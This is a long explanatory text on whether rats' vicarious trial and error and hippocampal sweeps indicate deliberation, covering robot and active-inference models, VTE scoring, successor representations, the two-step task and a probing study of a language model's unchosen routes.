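Suppose the reward has been on the left for five runs. The links from reward through vision to turning have learned to steer the robot back towards what it saw there, while the links from touch to turning are learning to follow the cue. On the sixth run, the reward and the cue move to the right, and the two sets of links steer the robot in opposite directions.

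This network does not simulate the outcomes of the two turns. No unit represents the reward expected on the left alongside the reward expected on the right, and the network's activity never moves to represent a future position and then returns to the current one. The closest thing to a represented outcome is the view that the network associates with reward. That view is a single target, and the robot approaches it by reducing a mismatch, as a thermostat reduces the gap between room temperature and its setting.

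The researchers used simulated evolution to tune 49 settings, such as the rates of learning and forgetting, and kept robots that solved the maze every time. They counted a VTE whenever the robot's turning switched direction by more than a set amount. Of the 16 robots they compared, four swung back and forth a lot in early runs and less in later ones, as rats do, with a peak on the sixth or seventh run, just after the reward first moved. Counts stayed low in five robots and high in another five. The other two, whose networks had fewer connections, also had low counts.

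This shows that a burst of VTE soon after the rules change, followed by a decline, can come from a conflict between two learned associations, so that pattern alone doesn't establish deliberation. One robot that behaves this way is enough to make the point, so it doesn't matter much that most of the 16 behaved differently.

The robot results do not rule out more detailed versions of the reply, because the robot behaves only partly like a rat. It cannot pause, and pausing is half of what VTE means. It made many of its swings in the cross arm, after it had reached the cue and in at least one case after it had hit the back wall, whereas a rat hesitates before it commits itself. Every robot found the reward on all 100 runs, so VTE declined without any improvement in choices. The researchers did not test the robot on anything like the adjustable wait, where rats hesitate again late in a session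 when they break a routine, or on offers close to an individual's limit.

A conflict account might be extended to some of those cases, because the urges to stay and to leave should be about equally strong near a person's limit. It is harder to apply to the rats studied by Papale and colleagues, which hesitated least once they had made the two arms about equally attractive. Explaining that result would require the further assumption that alternating between the arms had itself become a strong habit.

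An experiment could separate the two accounts more cleanly by changing the value of one food outside the maze, as in outcome devaluation, and then observing the animal's first run. The animal would not yet have learned a new response that could conflict with the old one, so extra VTE on that run would favour deliberation.

The researchers, however, take their results as support for the idea that VTE can represent deliberation, though they grant that it is difficult to say the robots deliberated. They found that preventing the swings in the four rat-like robots reduced their success, and that these robots' success varied less when they started from new positions. They trace the swings to chaotic activity in the network, in which small differences grow quickly, and think this activity gives the robot fresh experience to learn from by continually varying its path.

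That conclusion depends on defining deliberation loosely, as continuous adjustment under uncertainty. The robot adjusts continuously without comparing outcomes. The test of whether the swings were useful is also ambiguous, because forcing the robot to hold its heading removes some of its steering as well as its vicarious trial and error (VTE).

### Looking at the world and consulting memory

A driver who can't find their car may scan the car park or try to remember where they left it. Both are ways of getting information, and Pezzulo and colleagues treat them as the same kind of act. Their model belongs to active inference, a theory in which an agent values information as well as reward. Before each move it gives every available plan, π, a value:

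$$V(\pi) = \underbrace{E\left[\ln P(o)\right]}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{E\left[D\big(b(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,b(s\mid\pi)\big)\right]}_{\text{information}}$$

Here E is an average over the observations, o, that the agent expects. P(o) is high for observations the agent prefers, such as food. In the second term, b is the agent's beliefs about hidden facts, s, such as which arm holds the food, and D measures how far an observation would shift those beliefs. The agent adds up these values over the steps of the plan.

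In the simulated T-maze, the agent can go straight to an arm or first make an imaginary visit to one, which represents recalling what happened there. Recall points to the correct arm 85 percent of the time. Pezzulo and colleagues list values of 2 for the reward, −2 for a wrong choice and −0.1 for an imaginary visit.

Recall should fade as the agent becomes surer where the food is. An agent that has no idea would gain about 0.27 units of information from recalling once, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for doing so. An agent that is already 95 percent sure would gain about 0.06, which is less than the penalty. This calculation leaves out the delay that recall adds and doesn't weigh whole plans, as the full model does, but recall fades in the full model too. In the simulation, the agent consulted memory on the first few trials and then stopped. It started again on the twelfth, after the food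 had moved on the eleventh.

In another simulation, a maze had two junctions in a row, and the agent consulted memory almost only at the second, where it could not undo a mistake. In a different simulation, both arms of the maze held food, one twice as much as the other. The agent hardly consulted memory, although it was still quite uncertain which arm was better, because even the poorer arm was worth more than stopping to think. If uncertainty alone caused VTE, VTE should have been common in that simulation.

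The model supports the idea that VTE reflects something cognitive, but it also weakens the case that VTE marks deliberation. The simulated agent evaluates all its plans on every trial, whether or not it consults memory. Pezzulo and colleagues call the trials without recall habitual, yet they also describe all the agent's behaviour as model-based. If deliberation means choosing by comparing represented outcomes, this agent deliberates even when it shows no VTE. Its VTE indicates that it lacks a piece of information, which one act of recall usually supplied in the T-maze, because food that is not on the left must be on the right.

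An observer also cannot use the model to tell whether a real rat is looking or remembering, because both enter the equation in the same way and the simulated agent makes no head movements. Pezzulo and colleagues assume that the agent's imaginary visits correspond to vicarious trial and error (VTE). Johnson and colleagues make this connection explicitly, proposing that the animal samples its memory instead of the space in front of it and that the head movement is a visible trace of this sampling.

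Experimenters can at least make looking less useful. In Bett and colleagues' forked maze, a rat probably learned little about which box had the open bowl by looking down an alley, whereas in the curtain task it had to see the colours. So it makes sense that damage to the hippocampus affected VTE in the maze, if it affected it anywhere. But at the start of a block, the rat could not know from memory where the food was either. At most it could remember which boxes it had already tried. A control rat that glanced from alley to alley may have been recalling those boxes, or may only have been working out where it was.

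### Hesitation or a quirk of the score

These arguments assume that experimenters have counted the right movements, but experimenters define VTE in quite different ways. *The Road Not Taken*, a study of decision-making in rats, counted a pass as VTE if its IdPhi, the total change in direction, was more than half a standard deviation above the session's average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would label about 31 percent of passes as VTE in every session, however decisive the rat was. The program in *BehaviorDEPOT is a simple, flexible tool for automated behavioral detection* requires at least 0.6 seconds in the choice zone and one head turn, because these values agreed best with human judgements.

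*Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex* used speed alone to identify candidate VTEs, counting one whenever a rat slowed to below 5 centimetres a second near the junction. This happened on 8 of 62 correct trials for one animal and 3 of 110 for another. The rule would count a rat that stopped and stared straight ahead, which could have a low IdPhi, and miss one that swung its head while trotting past, which could have a high IdPhi.

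When scores fall into two separate groups, as they did at the first junction in Hasz and Redish's experiment, a researcher can place the cut-off in the gap between them rather than choose it arbitrarily. But whether scores separate this way depends on the task, and a cut-off that suits one maze may not suit another.

The shape of a rat's path can also raise its score without deliberation. In an invented example, one rat makes a tight right turn, changing direction by 90 degrees. Another drifts 30 degrees left to take the same corner wide, then swings 120 degrees right. Its changes of direction total 150 degrees, though it never considered the left arm. When the head barely moves, small tracking errors can look like large changes of direction. Smoothing the recorded path reduces the error but may also remove small glances.

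Similar problems arise with people. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed recordings of people who had learned one route through a virtual maze and then had to reach landmarks in it. It counted vicarious trial and error (VTE) whenever a person moved slowly while turning fast. Four dead ends had to be excluded because people slowed down there so often that the slowing could not have reflected decisions.

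In the rest of the maze, VTE was about equally correlated with two features of a location: how much a person needed to know about the goal to choose a direction there (0.61), and how many of the shortest routes between other places ran through it (0.64). The first correlation suggests deliberation. The second is ambiguous, because people may think more at a busy junction, but there is also more to look at and there are more ways to turn. Lancia and colleagues also found less VTE in people who took the shortest path, perhaps because they had planned it before they set off, in which case some of the best planning in the experiment produced little VTE at the junctions.

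### Training a classifier to recognise VTE

One response to these problems is to combine several measurements. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* (Miles, Kidder and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that filmed nine rats in a plus-shaped maze. On each trial a rat started from the north or south arm and had to choose the east or west arm, whichever it had not chosen the time before. Four trained raters marked a pass as vicarious trial and error (VTE) if the rat seemed to look at least once towards the arm it did not take. They agreed on more than 90 percent of passes, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters split two against two. Of the remaining 828 passes, 142 were VTE.

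IdPhi was higher on average for the passes that the raters called VTE, but the two groups overlapped so much that IdPhi could not reliably separate them, even at the best cut-off the researchers could find for their data.

They then described each path by a combination of features: how widely it spread in each direction, how long the rat spent at the choice point, its IdPhi, how well a smooth curve fitted it, and how wavy that curve was. They gave these features to two standard classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each pass the majority label among the five most similar passes that people have already labelled. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two kinds of pass. The researchers trained each classifier on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

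Since five passes in six were not VTE, a classifier that never reported VTE would have been right 83 percent of the time. Miles and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of each kind. This makes the comparison fair but inflates precision, the share of reported VTEs that the raters also labelled VTE. The last row of the table gives estimated precision for the original mix of 142 VTE and 686 non-VTE passes, assuming the classifiers made errors at the same rates.

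| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equal numbers | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Share of the raters' VTEs found | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Precision, equal numbers | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Precision, original mix (estimate) | 0.63 | 0.70 |

On the original mix of passes, the support vector machine would find about 112 of the 142 VTEs and raise about 47 false alarms, so roughly three in ten of the passes it flagged would be ones the raters had called ordinary. It would probably do somewhat worse on a new recording, which would include the ambiguous passes the researchers dropped. This accuracy is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of laps, but not for saying with much confidence what a rat did on a particular lap.

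Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only reproduce the raters' judgement that a rat had looked towards the other arm. Miles and colleagues say that VTE may be related to deliberation without being identical to it. They also trained classifiers on electrical rhythms from the hippocampus. Classifiers that used rhythms recorded during the choice did better than chance but worse than those that used the rat's path, and adding the rhythms to the path features did not improve the results.

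## The case that choices alone cannot reveal how they were made

Some researchers accept that rats and programs may plan, but think that an agent's choices alone can never identify the process behind them, because many internal processes can lead to the same choice. Sion calls this problem behavioural underdetermination. For example, one calculator might multiply 7 by 8, and another might look the product up in a table. Both display 56, and no list of their answers, however long, shows which one multiplies.

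In principle, the claim that choices alone cannot reveal how they were made is hard to dispute. For any agent, one could list what it does after every possible history of observations, and a machine that followed the list would behave identically. But the list would be so long for any interesting agent that an observer could reasonably ignore this possibility. The objection therefore matters in practice only if some process that needs fairly little computation can imitate planning in the experiments people actually run, and researchers have found several that can.

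### Flexible choice from stored predictions

Outcome devaluation is supposed to separate agents that work out consequences from agents that rely on stored values. But an agent that uses a method called the successor representation can pass this test without tracing any route when it chooses. For each place, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other place afterwards. It stores the places' rewards separately from these expected visits, and combines the two when it chooses.

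The method comes from rearranging the usual formula for value, as *Reward Bases* shows. The value of a place is the reward there, plus the reward expected one step later, two steps later and so on, with a discount γ for each step of delay. If r lists the rewards and T holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place, then

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\,r = M r$$

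Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the agent's present place. M contains the expected visits but no rewards, so the agent can learn it in advance. When a reward changes, the agent changes one number in r and computes the new values with one round of multiplication and addition.

Daw's maze makes this concrete. A left turn at junction A leads to B, whose arms hold 5 and 0, and a right turn leads to C, whose arms hold 0 and 1. Suppose a rat has explored the maze, turning each way equally often at B and C. It now expects a left turn at A to take it to each of B's arms half the time, and a right turn to take it to each of C's arms half the time. Leaving out the discount,

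- left is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5
- right is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

so the rat turns left. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after it eats the food that was worth 5. Left is now worth 0 and right is still worth 0.5, so the rat turns right on its first run, as a planner would.

This rat deliberates in a loose sense, because it represents what tends to follow each turn and compares the results. But it does not search, or imagine one route and then the other. The argument that a pause indicates deliberation assumes that working out consequences takes time at the junction. This rat did most of that work on earlier runs, so it has little reason to pause.

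But stored predictions can go out of date. Suppose the experimenter swaps the passages beyond B and C, and lets the rat discover this by putting it down at B and at C but never at A. At A, a rat that plans combines what it learned at B and C with what it knows about where each turn leads, so it turns right, towards the 5. A rat that relies on stored predictions has corrected them for B and C but not for A, so it still turns left.

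The predictions also depend on the rat's habits. After long training in the original maze, the rat always takes the better arm at each second junction, so it expects never to visit the empty arm at C. If the experimenter puts food worth 10 in that arm and shows it to the rat, the rat still assigns a value of 1 to a right turn and 5 to a left turn.

| Change made away from junction A | Planner's next turn at A | With stored predictions | With stored values |
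|---|---|---|---|
| The food worth 5 becomes worthless | Right | Right | Left |
| The passages beyond B and C swap | Right | Left | Left |
| Food worth 10 appears in an arm the rat never takes | Right | Left | Left |

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated larger mazes and found the same failures. In one test, they placed an agent beside a new barrier so that it learned the way was blocked. When it started from its usual place, it still headed for the barrier.

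They then repaired the method by having the agent remember individual moves and replay them while it rests. In each replay, it updates its predictions as if it had made the move again, assuming that it would next take the best action it currently knows of. With enough replay, such as the 10,000 remembered moves allowed in one test, it passed all the tests that a planner passes. But it still chooses by consulting a stored table, and an observer who sees only its choices after a long rest could not tell that it had done the computation beforehand.

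### The two-step task and its imitators

An experimenter can't keep making a rat ill, so devaluation yields very few informative choices per animal. Researchers designed the two-step task to provide hundreds. On each trial, a person chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to state *a* 70 percent of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and B does the reverse. In either state, the person then chooses between two more options, whose chances of reward drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

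Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose a person chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b*, and wins. Someone who relies on stored values will tend to choose A again, because a win followed it. A planner will tend to switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*. After a loss in *b*, the planner will tend to stay with A. Researchers measure how often people repeat their first choice after each combination of transition and outcome. If a win makes people stay after a common transition but switch after a rare one, researchers usually take this as a sign of model-based choice.

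The original task gives people little reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated it with well-tuned agents in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* and found that a planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and an agent using stored values on 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no extra reward. Animals tend to give up on a demanding strategy that brings little extra reward, so researchers who want to test animals need a more predictable version of the task.

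Akam and colleagues studied such a version. The common transition happened on 80 percent of trials, and there was no second choice. One state gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planning now did better than relying on stored values, winning on 64.9 percent of trials compared with 59.4 percent. But the same changes also made planning easier to imitate.

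Even the agent with stored values now seemed to plan. Suppose *a* is currently the better state, so A is the better choice. After an agent chooses A, 80 percent of trials end in either a common transition with a win or a rare transition with a loss (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). After it chooses B, only 20 percent do (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2). These two outcomes therefore mostly follow good choices. An agent is more likely to choose well when its stored value for the better option is already much higher, and it will then probably repeat that choice whatever happens. So it repeats its choice most often after the same outcomes that make a planner do so, even though it ignores transitions.

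Researchers correct for this problem by adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was the better one at the time. The correction removes the false sign of planning, but it also reduced the measured effect in the true planner by about a third.

It doesn't help with two other imitators. One of them learns a fixed habit for each possible ending of the previous trial:

| Previous trial, after choosing A | Stored values favour | A planner favours | The learned habit |
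|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to *a*, win | A | A | After a win in *a*, choose A |
| Common transition to *a*, loss | B | B | After a loss in *a*, choose B |
| Rare transition to *b*, win | A | B | After a win in *b*, choose B |
| Rare transition to *b*, loss | B | A | After a loss in *b*, choose A |

The habits match the planner's preferences in every row. An agent can learn them by trial and error, because a win in *a* predicts that A is a good choice. After that, it doesn't need to know where A and B lead. An observer can still distinguish this agent from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because only the previous trial affects this agent's choice, whereas older trials have a gradually fading influence on a planner.

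The other imitator also passes that check. It treats either *a* or *b* as currently the better state and keeps a running estimate of the probability that it is *a*. If the estimate starts at 50 percent, a win in *a* raises it to 80 percent, and a second win there raises it to about 94 percent. A fixed rule then chooses A when *a* is probably better and B otherwise. The influence of older trials also fades in this agent. When Akam and colleagues tuned it and the planner to win as often as possible, it did about as well as the planner.

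The two agents could be told apart only by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. This comparison used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, while a person typically does about 200 trials. Real subjects may also mix strategies, or use one that nobody has modelled.

None of this shows that people who seem to plan are using such habits. Experimenters usually explain the task to them in advance, and they have little time to discover the shortcuts in a few hundred trials. The concern is greater for animals, which may do many thousands of trials before researchers begin the recordings they care about.

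Akam and colleagues suggested occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b*. A win in *a* is then no longer enough to determine which option to choose. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task built this way, partly to block these habits. A more elaborate imitator could still track which state is better and which way the transitions run, with a fixed response for each of the four combinations, though it would have more to learn.

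An observer can also mistake a planner for an agent that relies on stored values, because a planner may choose a whole sequence of actions at the start and carry it out without reconsidering. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* addresses this possibility.

### Whether hesitating rats chose like planners

The two-step task could also test whether vicarious trial and error (VTE) indicates deliberation. If it does, rats should choose more like planners on laps when they hesitate. Hasz and Redish had nearly everything they needed to check this. Their rats ran through two junctions in a row, 74 laps per session on average. Both turns at the first junction led to the same second junction, where sounds and patterns on screens indicated which of two states the rat was in. Each turn at the first junction led to its usual state on 80 percent of laps. The rats always got food after a wait of 1 to 30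 seconds, and the waits drifted separately for each of the four final options.

The rats' waits were 3.3 seconds shorter on average than random choices would have produced, so they had learned something. Hasz and Redish compared learning rules using a score that penalises complexity, where a gap of more than 7 points counts as substantial. The best-fitting blend of model-based and model-free choice put about two-thirds of the weight on the model-based part. This blend beat the purely model-based rule by 69 points, and the purely model-based rule beat the purely model-free one by 94.

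These fits are less solid than the gaps suggest. The estimated learning rates were so low that Hasz and Redish called them suspicious, and some rats preferred certain feeders day after day regardless of the wait, a preference that none of the rules included. The blend also describes all the laps together, so it doesn't show which laps were model-based, and Hasz and Redish did not report whether laps with VTE were more model-based than other laps.

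Hasz and Redish reported only indirect evidence. Rare transitions, which were unexpected, increased VTE at the second junction. The model-based and model-free rules tend to disagree after a rare transition on the previous lap, but such a transition had no clear effect of its own on VTE at the first junction (p = 0.096). It had an effect only in combination with the previous wait and with whether the rat was about to repeat its choice. Hasz and Redish take this as a sign that the rats were weighing several facts together. That is possible, but a conflict between learned urges could depend on the same combination.

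They also found that rats tended to do slightly more VTE at the second junction on laps when they had done more at the first, and suggest that rats deliberate for whole laps at a time. But the link was very weak, and they estimated that VTE at one junction accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation at the other.

A direct test would be to check whether, on laps that follow a rare transition, the rats chose as a planner would more often when they hesitated than when they did not. A positive result would connect hesitation with planner-like choices, two signs of deliberation that so far rest on separate arguments. It would still not prove that the rats were planning, because other strategies can produce the same choices. Hasz and Redish cite this problem as a reason to record brain activity.

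### Looking for the unchosen route inside a language model

According to Sion, seeing inside the agent would help an observer less than one might expect, because three claims are easy to confuse. The agent's activity may contain information about a possible future (content), the agent may construct or update that information (computation), and the information may affect what the agent does (causal guidance). A rat with a successor representation has content about both arms and uses it to choose, but it does not trace the routes at the junction.

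Sion draws four principles from this:

1. A correct choice does not establish which process produced it.
2. If researchers can read a possible future from an agent's activity, it does not follow that the agent constructed that future step by step.
3. Information that researchers can read may play no part in the choice.
4. If researchers fail to find information, they have learned something about the instrument and the cases they tested, and the information may still be there.

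The experiments applied these principles to Gemma-4-31B, a language model from Google. Each problem was a written description of a small network of places. Two opening moves led to separate branches with rewards at the end, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better move. Sion first checked that the model could solve such problems. Three other models got only 55 to 61 percent of the easiest problems right, close to guessing. Gemma solved all 60 two-step problems in a separate check, and 48 of 60 four-step problems.

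Sion then trained a probe on the model's internal activity just before the answer, to identify which of six candidates was the place two steps along the branch that the model did not choose. Sion tested the probe on 293 pairs of problems in which this branch differed but the better move stayed the same, and counted a success only if the probe was right about both problems. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, while guessing would succeed on about 2.8%. A simple baseline that used seven features of the problem's text and the model's answer, but no internal activity, succeeded on 19.5%.

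Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even place names that appeared in the problem, so its results don't show that the model ignored the route it rejected. The probe had compared the model's activity with general representations of those names, rather than those the model formed while reading them in the problem. A version that used the representations formed during reading did much better, succeeding on up to about 0.69 of pairs in the development data.

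That success was also misleading. Only two places were two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder could find the one on the chosen branch and output the other without using any information about the rejected route. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it succeeded on 82% of pairs.

So Sion redesigned the problems. The rejected branch now forked into two paths, one through a place X and the other through a place Y. In one version of each problem, X led to a reward and Y to a dead end, and in the paired version the outcomes were swapped. The model's answer stayed the same. So did its representations of X and Y, because the model read both names before it reached the text that differed.

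This design limits what a decoder can achieve from the answer and those representations alone. Its inputs are identical in the two versions, so it must respond to both in the same way. Say it names X with probability p. It is right with probability p when X leads to the reward, and with probability at most 1 − p when Y does. If the versions are equally common, its accuracy is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

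The 50 percent limit also applies to a decoder that always gives the same response to the same input, where p is 0 or 1. A probe that reliably does better than 50 percent must be using another source of information, such as the model's activity just before it answers.

Sion scored each problem in the redesigned test separately, against a baseline of 50 percent. Sion had at first planned to score pairs and treat anything reliably above 25 percent as a finding, because two independent guesses between X and Y are both right a quarter of the time. But a decoder with no information that always gives opposite answers to the two versions gets both right half the time. In simulations, such a decoder met the planned criterion every time.

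In the redesigned test, the probe was right 52.1 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.18). The probing method was no longer an obvious explanation for the poor result, because it identified the first place on the chosen route, from twelve candidates, 88.6 percent of the time, and the chosen route's continuation 75.6 percent of the time. Accuracy for the unchosen route rose to 70.3 percent when the text that differed came before the place names. The representations of X and Y could then differ between the two versions, so the 50 percent limit no longer applied.

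Sion leaves open the possibility that the model represents the route it rejects. The work covers one model, one kind of puzzle and one kind of probe, and the redesigned test was exploratory. Sion did not run a confirmatory test because, even with 600 groups of problems, it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. Other researchers have found information about unused continuations inside language models.

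These experiments are limited evidence that choices alone are uninformative, because they don't include a model that chooses well without representing its alternatives. They do show that a reader with full access to a competent model's activity can still be unsure whether it represented the other route. An observer who sees only the final letter has far less information.

### What a well-chosen change can rule out

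The 50 percent limit also applies to an observer of behaviour. If a planner and a perfect imitator are equally likely to be the one acting behind a screen, and both would make the same choices, the observer gets the same record either way and can only guess which one acted. This holds only while the records are the same, so a defender of behavioural tests can reply that the experimenter should find a change to which planners and imitators respond differently.

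Such changes exist for every simple method discussed so far. Russek and colleagues varied the settings of their simulated agents widely and found none that let a failing method pass. An agent with only stored values, however fast it learned, could not take the right detour from the start on its first run. So if an animal takes it, stored values alone cannot explain its behaviour. A failure is less informative, because some settings also made a capable method fail.

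de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, used changes of this kind on a larger scale. Nine rats searched for a hidden goal in an arena made of 100 removable floor sections, and 18 people did the same in virtual reality. The researchers took sections away to create 25 layouts in turn, with ten trials on each. They then asked which of three simulated learners best predicted each move. Successor representations did best on 60 percent of the rats' trials and 70 percent of the people's, and stored values did worst overall. Being the best of three doesn't make successor representations the right answer, since a method that nobody simulated might fit better still. The poor fit of stored values is the firmer result.

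*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* found that people also adjusted their preferences more when rewards swapped places than when the routes to them did, as they should if they relied on stored predictions. They still adjusted partly to the changed routes, and took longer to respond, which suggests that they combined stored predictions with some planning.

But a planner that learns about rewards faster than about routes would show a similar unevenness. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to check that people had learned the new routes as well as the new rewards.

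Time limits can distinguish between methods that lead to the same choices. The replaying agent of Russek and colleagues needs rest before the choice, while a planner needs time during it. Keeping an agent busy between trials should therefore harm the replaying agent most, and hurrying it at the junction should harm the planner most. Response times can also help. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) used them in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* to study how people learn to predict future states.

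Varying many things at once also makes deliberation harder to imitate with habits. A maze with 20 doors, each open or shut, has more than a million layouts. Learning a habit for each would take an enormous amount of training, whereas an agent with a map needs only to know which doors are open. An agent that reliably finds the shortest open path in layouts it has never seen almost certainly uses knowledge of how the places connect.

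That conclusion concerns what the agent knows much more than how it uses the knowledge. The agent may compare several routes at the junction, or it may have worked out its choice during a rest. It may also start with one route and revise it wherever a door is shut, without comparing it to another. Changing the task shows which facts control a choice better than it shows when, or by what steps, the agent used them.

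The change also has to be new to the agent. A rat that experiences enough reversals of the two-step task can learn a response to reversals. The experimenter then needs a different change, and the rat may eventually learn a response to that one too.

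## Do hippocampal sweeps show that a rat is weighing its options?

Many researchers interpret vicarious trial and error (VTE) as deliberation largely because of the hippocampal activity that accompanies it. When a rat is at a junction, this activity seems to represent positions along one arm of the maze and then along the other, roughly as one would expect if the rat were imagining two trips. Head movements alone can't distinguish a comparison of outcomes from a conflict between two habits, so the case for deliberation depends heavily on these recordings. But researchers have to infer the positions from the firing of dozens or hundreds of neurons, and part of the current dispute is about that inference.

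### Reading a position from spikes

Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. The area where a cell fires is its place field. One cell might fire halfway up the stem of a T-maze and another near the end of the left arm. While a rat moves, hippocampal activity also rises and falls between 6 and 12 times a second. This is the theta rhythm, and one cycle lasts about an eighth of a second.

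Within a cycle, place cells tend to fire in order. Cells with fields at or just behind the rat fire first and cells with fields farther ahead fire later, so the represented position runs ahead of the animal and then jumps back. Each run is a sweep. To see one, researchers have to convert spikes, the electrical pulses of single neurons, into positions. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, did it like this:

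1. They recorded the rat's position and its neurons' spikes together. For each cell *i*, they divided the number of spikes at each place *x* by the time the rat spent there, which gave the cell's usual firing rate at that place, *f*ᵢ(*x*).
2. They cut each theta cycle into overlapping windows of a sixth of a cycle, or 14 to 28 milliseconds.
3. In each window they counted the spikes from each cell, *s*ᵢ.
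4. For every place on the map, they worked out how well those counts fitted a rat standing there, and took the best-fitting place as the decoded position.

If the cells fire independently and no place is more likely than another in advance, the probability of place *x* given the spikes in a window of length Δt is

$$P(x \mid s) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_i f_i(x)^{s_i}\Big)\, \exp\!\Big(-\Delta t \sum_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

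The first factor is larger for places where the cells that fired usually fire. The second is smaller for places where many cells are usually active, because more spikes would be expected there.

In an invented example with two cells, one fires 20 times a second in the left arm and once a second everywhere else, and the other does the same for the right arm. While the rat is on the stem, the "left" cell fires twice in a 20-millisecond window and the "right" cell is silent. The left arm is then 400 times as probable as the right arm (20 squared), and about 270 times as probable as the stem, where the rat is.

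A single result like this could be noise. Such results become interesting when they form orderly sequences over thousands of cycles. The method is also limited because it always returns some place from the map made in the first step, and that map usually contains only places the rat has visited.

### Down one arm, then the other

Johnson and Redish published the best-known early observation of these sweeps in 2007. They recorded from CA3, part of the hippocampus, while rats ran through mazes made of T-junctions. As a rat made its decision, the position decoded from this activity swept forward down one path and then the other. The sweeps went mostly ahead of the rat rather than behind it, so they probably didn't just reflect where it had been. Similar sweeps occurred when rats were recovering from a mistake. The sweeps appeared to be the imagined trials that Gentry and Muenzinger had proposed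 almost eighty years earlier.

In 2020, Kay and colleagues found that as rats ran towards a fork, their hippocampal activity alternated between representing the two upcoming paths, one per theta cycle, about eight times a second. Single cells showed the same rhythm. A cell with its place field in the left arm might fire on every other cycle, and a cell with its field in the right arm on the cycles in between. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching became stronger as the rats neared the decision point, and cells representing opposite directions of travel switched in the same way.

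The alternation between arms fits the idea of weighing options, but it fits vicarious trial and error (VTE) less well. It went on while the rats were running, so it doesn't need a pause. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) point out in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* that it also did not predict which arm the rat would take.

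Hippocampal sweeps could be part of deliberation even though they don't predict the rat's choice, just as a shopper comparing two jars has to read both labels, whichever jar they buy. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, suggest that such activity represents possibilities in general, not only events the animal expects. But if the hippocampus only represents the possibilities, something else has to compare them, and the case for deliberation needs evidence of that comparison too.

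*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Tang, Shin and Jadhav, 2021) examined the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports working memory and decisions. Nine rats learned a W-shaped maze in a single day. From a side arm they had to return to the centre, and from the centre they had to go to the side arm they had not visited last. By the end, they were correct on about 93 percent of return trips and about 81 percent of outward trips.

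Tang and colleagues also found fast sequences in the prefrontal cortex, in the same theta cycles as the hippocampal ones. The hippocampal sequences covered the alternatives, while the prefrontal ones predicted the coming choice. This suggests that the hippocampus represents the options and the prefrontal cortex selects one. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, describe a wider circuit that might separate possible futures by representing them in alternating theta cycles.

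Other results from the same rats complicate this account. When Tang and colleagues decoded activity in coarser steps, each about as long as a theta cycle, activity in both regions predicted the rat's choice well above chance while it was still on the central stem. The hippocampus carried information about the chosen arm even while its sweeps covered both arms, so the rat may already have made its choice. A trained rat can choose without comparing outcomes, because it needs only to remember which arm it visited last and apply the task's rule.

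The rats' errors also suggest that sweeps may not be part of the decision. When a rat went to the wrong arm, its sequences during the run were much as usual, but its replay before the run was different. Replay is a burst of place-cell firing that traces a path while the animal is still, accompanied by brief, fast ripples in the hippocampus instead of the theta rhythm. If mistakes begin in replay before the rat sets off, sweeps on the stem may come too late to affect the choice.

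### The same alternation where there is nothing to choose

A harder challenge to the idea that sweeps show deliberation came from rats that had no junction in front of them. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats looking for crumbs in a square box 1.5 metres wide. Most of their electrodes were in and around the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. This cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many places in a regular hexagonal pattern.

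The decoded position again swept outwards in each theta cycle, in a straight line about 24 degrees to one side of the direction the rat's head was pointing, and usually to the other side on the next cycle. In about 80 percent of runs of three successive sweeps, the direction went left–right–left or right–left–right, compared with 61 percent when Vollan and colleagues shuffled the sweeps. Sweeps decoded from place cells in the hippocampus followed much the same pattern about 20 milliseconds later, which suggests that the hippocampus may get its sweeps from the entorhinal cortex.

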